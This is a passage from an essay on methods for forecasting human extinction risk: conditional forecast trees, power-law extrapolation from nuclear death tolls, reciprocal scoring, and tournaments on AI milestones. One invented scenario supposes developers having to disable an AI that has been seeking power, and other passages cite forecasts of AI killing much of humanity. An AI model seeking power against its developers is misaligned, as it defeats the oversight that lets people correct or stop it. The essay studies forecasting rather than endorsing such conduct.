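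Here is an invented tree that uses two of the events from the interviews. The first is that by 2030 AI systems shut many people out of some basic part of life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The second is that by 2050 developers have to disable an expensive AI because it has been seeking power. The forecaster starts at 2%, thinks the first event would triple the risk, and thinks the second would then double it again:

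| What has happened | Chance of getting there | Forecast of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100% | 2% |
| No first event by 2030 | 90% | 1.6% |
| First event by 2030 | 10% | 6% |
| First event, but no second by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Both events | 4% | 12% |

With a tree like this, the forecaster commits to a reaction before the news arrives, and in 2030 anyone can check whether the forecast moved to 1.6% or 6% as promised. The tree also makes it easier to locate a disagreement. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's chain of events and filling in one's own probabilities, which would show whether two people disagree about how likely the events are or about what the events would imply for extinction risk.

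McCaslin and her co-authors turned the interviews into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters estimate how much each answer would change their forecasts. They then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

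The platforms' questions were easy to improve on, because users choose questions that interest them, not ones that might signal extinction. The eight judges were all fairly sceptical about AI risk, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. Even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, had only 6% of the value of knowing the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues describe their method as labour-intensive and suggest using language models or shorter interviews to reduce the work.

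The weakest link in the invented tree is the step from both events to a 12% risk of extinction. Forecasters can check the 10% estimate against what happens by 2030 and, if the first event happens, the 40% estimate for the second against what happens by 2050. But they will have no set of worlds in which both events happened, so they can't count how often extinction followed. If the forecaster overstates each event's effect by a factor of two, the last figure will be four times too high, and observations before 2100 may not reveal the error.

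### Ten million deaths

Forecasters can also ask about a disaster that most people would survive. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima. The median was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

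To get from 10 million deaths to extinction, one needs a rule for how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. A common choice for wars and pandemics is a power law:

P(at least x deaths) = P(at least 10 million) × (10 million / x)^α

The exponent α is the one from the dispute between Taleb and Tetlock, where a smaller value means a fatter tail. If we take extinction to mean 8 billion deaths, it is 800 times as large as the disaster in the question:

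| α | Share of such disasters that kill everyone | Extinction risk from the experts' 5% | From the superforecasters' 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 28 | 0.18% | 0.035% |
| 1 | 1 in 800 | 0.006% | 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.0002% | 0.00004% |

The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of five, but the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 800. The assumed tail therefore matters far more than whose forecast we start from.

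We can't tell from past wars which row to use, since no war has come close to killing everyone. The forecasters' own opinions imply a thinner tail than any in the table. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 and a 0.01% chance of nuclear extinction. That is a 183-fold drop for ten times as many deaths, or an α of about 2.3. But using this α means relying on the superforecasters' extinction forecast, which the question about 10 million deaths was meant to replace.

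Extrapolating from smaller catastrophes to extinction along a smooth curve may be wrong. A nuclear war that killed 7 billion people would leave a billion survivors, mostly far from the targets, and the number of warheads might matter less to them than whether crops could still grow. For AI, the groups in the adversarial collaboration seem to have disagreed about how often a smaller catastrophe would be existential. The concerned participants' median forecast was 32% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics' was 1%. Compared with their final forecasts of existential catastrophe, these figures suggest that the concerned group expected roughly five in eight such disasters to be existential, and the sceptics roughly one in eight.

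Asking about a smaller disaster doesn't guarantee more consistent answers. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a higher probability to 800 million deaths from nuclear war by 2050 than the superforecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave to 10 million by 2045. The extra five years can't explain the difference. The surveys had different participants, and the tournament took place only months after Russia invaded Ukraine, which may have made nuclear war seem more likely.

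The main advantage of this question over one about extinction is that survivors could score a "yes". If nuclear weapons kill 10 million people by 2045, someone who was undecided between the two medians should become 83% confident in the experts' figure. If they don't, that person's confidence should fall only from 50% to 49%. We would therefore learn almost as little about this question from two decades without such a catastrophe as we would about extinction.

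A lower threshold would produce more cases but would require extrapolating further to reach extinction. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 lowers the extinction risk 28-fold if the threshold is 10 million deaths, and almost 900-fold if it is 10,000.

### Predicting another group's answer

The organisers of the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for the 2050 and 2100 questions, which let them score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which an organiser splits forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance from that median. The organiser can pay as soon as everyone has answered. Because the payment doesn't depend on humanity surviving, a forecast of zero no longer wins automatically.

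Forecasters might still coordinate on a lazy answer. Karger and his co-authors imagine an organiser who asks three people how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and offers a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change. But if two of them know that the third always does the work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people settle on without being able to talk to each other.

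In the experiment on the public, grading people on how well they predicted superforecasters' answers worked about as well as grading them on outcomes. Those predicting superforecasters' answers were slightly less accurate only when the comparison used the full range of values each person gave rather than their central estimates. All the questions, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, resolved within a few weeks.

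Most of the questions in a second study could not be checked against any outcome. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both also forecast total deaths without any new policy. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September.

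The 2020 result was near the edge of the top quarter of the range the forecasters had given, so their forecast wasn't far off. But it illustrates the main objection to reciprocal scoring, that it rewards forecasters for agreeing with each other whether or not they are right. If each team's median was close to the pooled one, a forecaster who had correctly predicted 379,000 would have earned less than one who said 280,000.

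Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters care somewhat about the truth as well as the prize. If a is the weight someone puts on being right and b the weight they put on matching the other team, their best answer is:

(a × own belief + b × expected median) / (a + b)

In their model, a forecaster's own estimate matches their prediction of the other team's median, because each person's best guess about the others is that they have seen similar evidence and reached the same conclusion. That is hard to believe about extinction. A forecaster who puts the risk from AI by 2100 at 3% but expects the other team's median to be 0.1% should answer 1.55% if they give the truth and the prize equal weight, and 0.39% if they give the prize nine times as much weight. After the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 people who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other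 seven said they had sometimes reported a number that differed from their belief, typically by about 15%.

The proposed safeguard is to recruit people with such good records that nobody has reason to expect biased answers from them, but nobody has such a record on extinction. Publishing a tournament's results also makes the expected median easy to look up, so the next round may mostly test whether people remember it.

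Like the Brier score, the squared distance differs very little between probabilities near zero. An organiser who wants forecasters to think about the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% would have to compare the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

### Building a record on AI milestones

Forecasters could also earn trust on extinction by building a record on AI progress. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for predicting when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They found that the field has no resolved forecasts to check calibration against, and recommended supporting tournaments on intermediate milestones. Two of the developments they want governments to watch for would make good questions: whether AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, and whether it has largely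 automated more than half of AI research.

If each question settled within 6 to 24 months, forecasters would get two to ten rounds of results in five years. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that telling skilled forecasters from lucky ones takes around 100 separate questions, and the original search for superforecasters did this in nine months. A large enough tournament on AI could therefore identify good forecasters well before 2031, though it would need more than 100 questions if many of them depended on the same advances.

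The questions would also need frequent replacement. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, after which the scores are of little use for measuring further progress. Questions about dates have a different problem, because experts' estimates of when machines will outperform people at every task can shift by 10 to 15 years with the framing of the question.

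Skill at predicting milestones may not carry over to predicting extinction. Milestone questions mostly test judgment about when a dangerous AI might arrive, not about whether it would then kill everyone. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group and the sceptics gave similar chances, 65% and 70%, to a milestone in AI coding by 2030, yet their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. The result on that milestone would therefore be little evidence for either group's view of the risk. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about risk, so those results don't show which group is right either.

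Researchers could partly test whether forecasting skill transfers by ranking forecasters on AI milestones, then checking whether the same people did best on questions about harm from AI. These questions could start with common events such as fraud and move on to rarer and deadlier accidents. If the ranking stayed much the same as the harms grew, that would be a good reason to listen to the top forecasters. A ranking that changed sharply once the questions reached fatal accidents would suggest that predicting what AI can do is a different skill from predicting what it will do to people.

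The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if the group turns out to be right about AI in 2030. That depends on how likely the group's skill is to carry over. Suppose milestone results make someone 95% confident that one forecaster understands AI progress better than another, and they see a one-in-ten chance that this understanding extends to extinction. If they were otherwise undecided, their confidence in that forecaster's extinction estimate should rise from 50% to 54.5%. This 4.5-point rise is more than three times the shift from surviving five years under a 5.1% forecast, but the one-in-ten chance is a guess.
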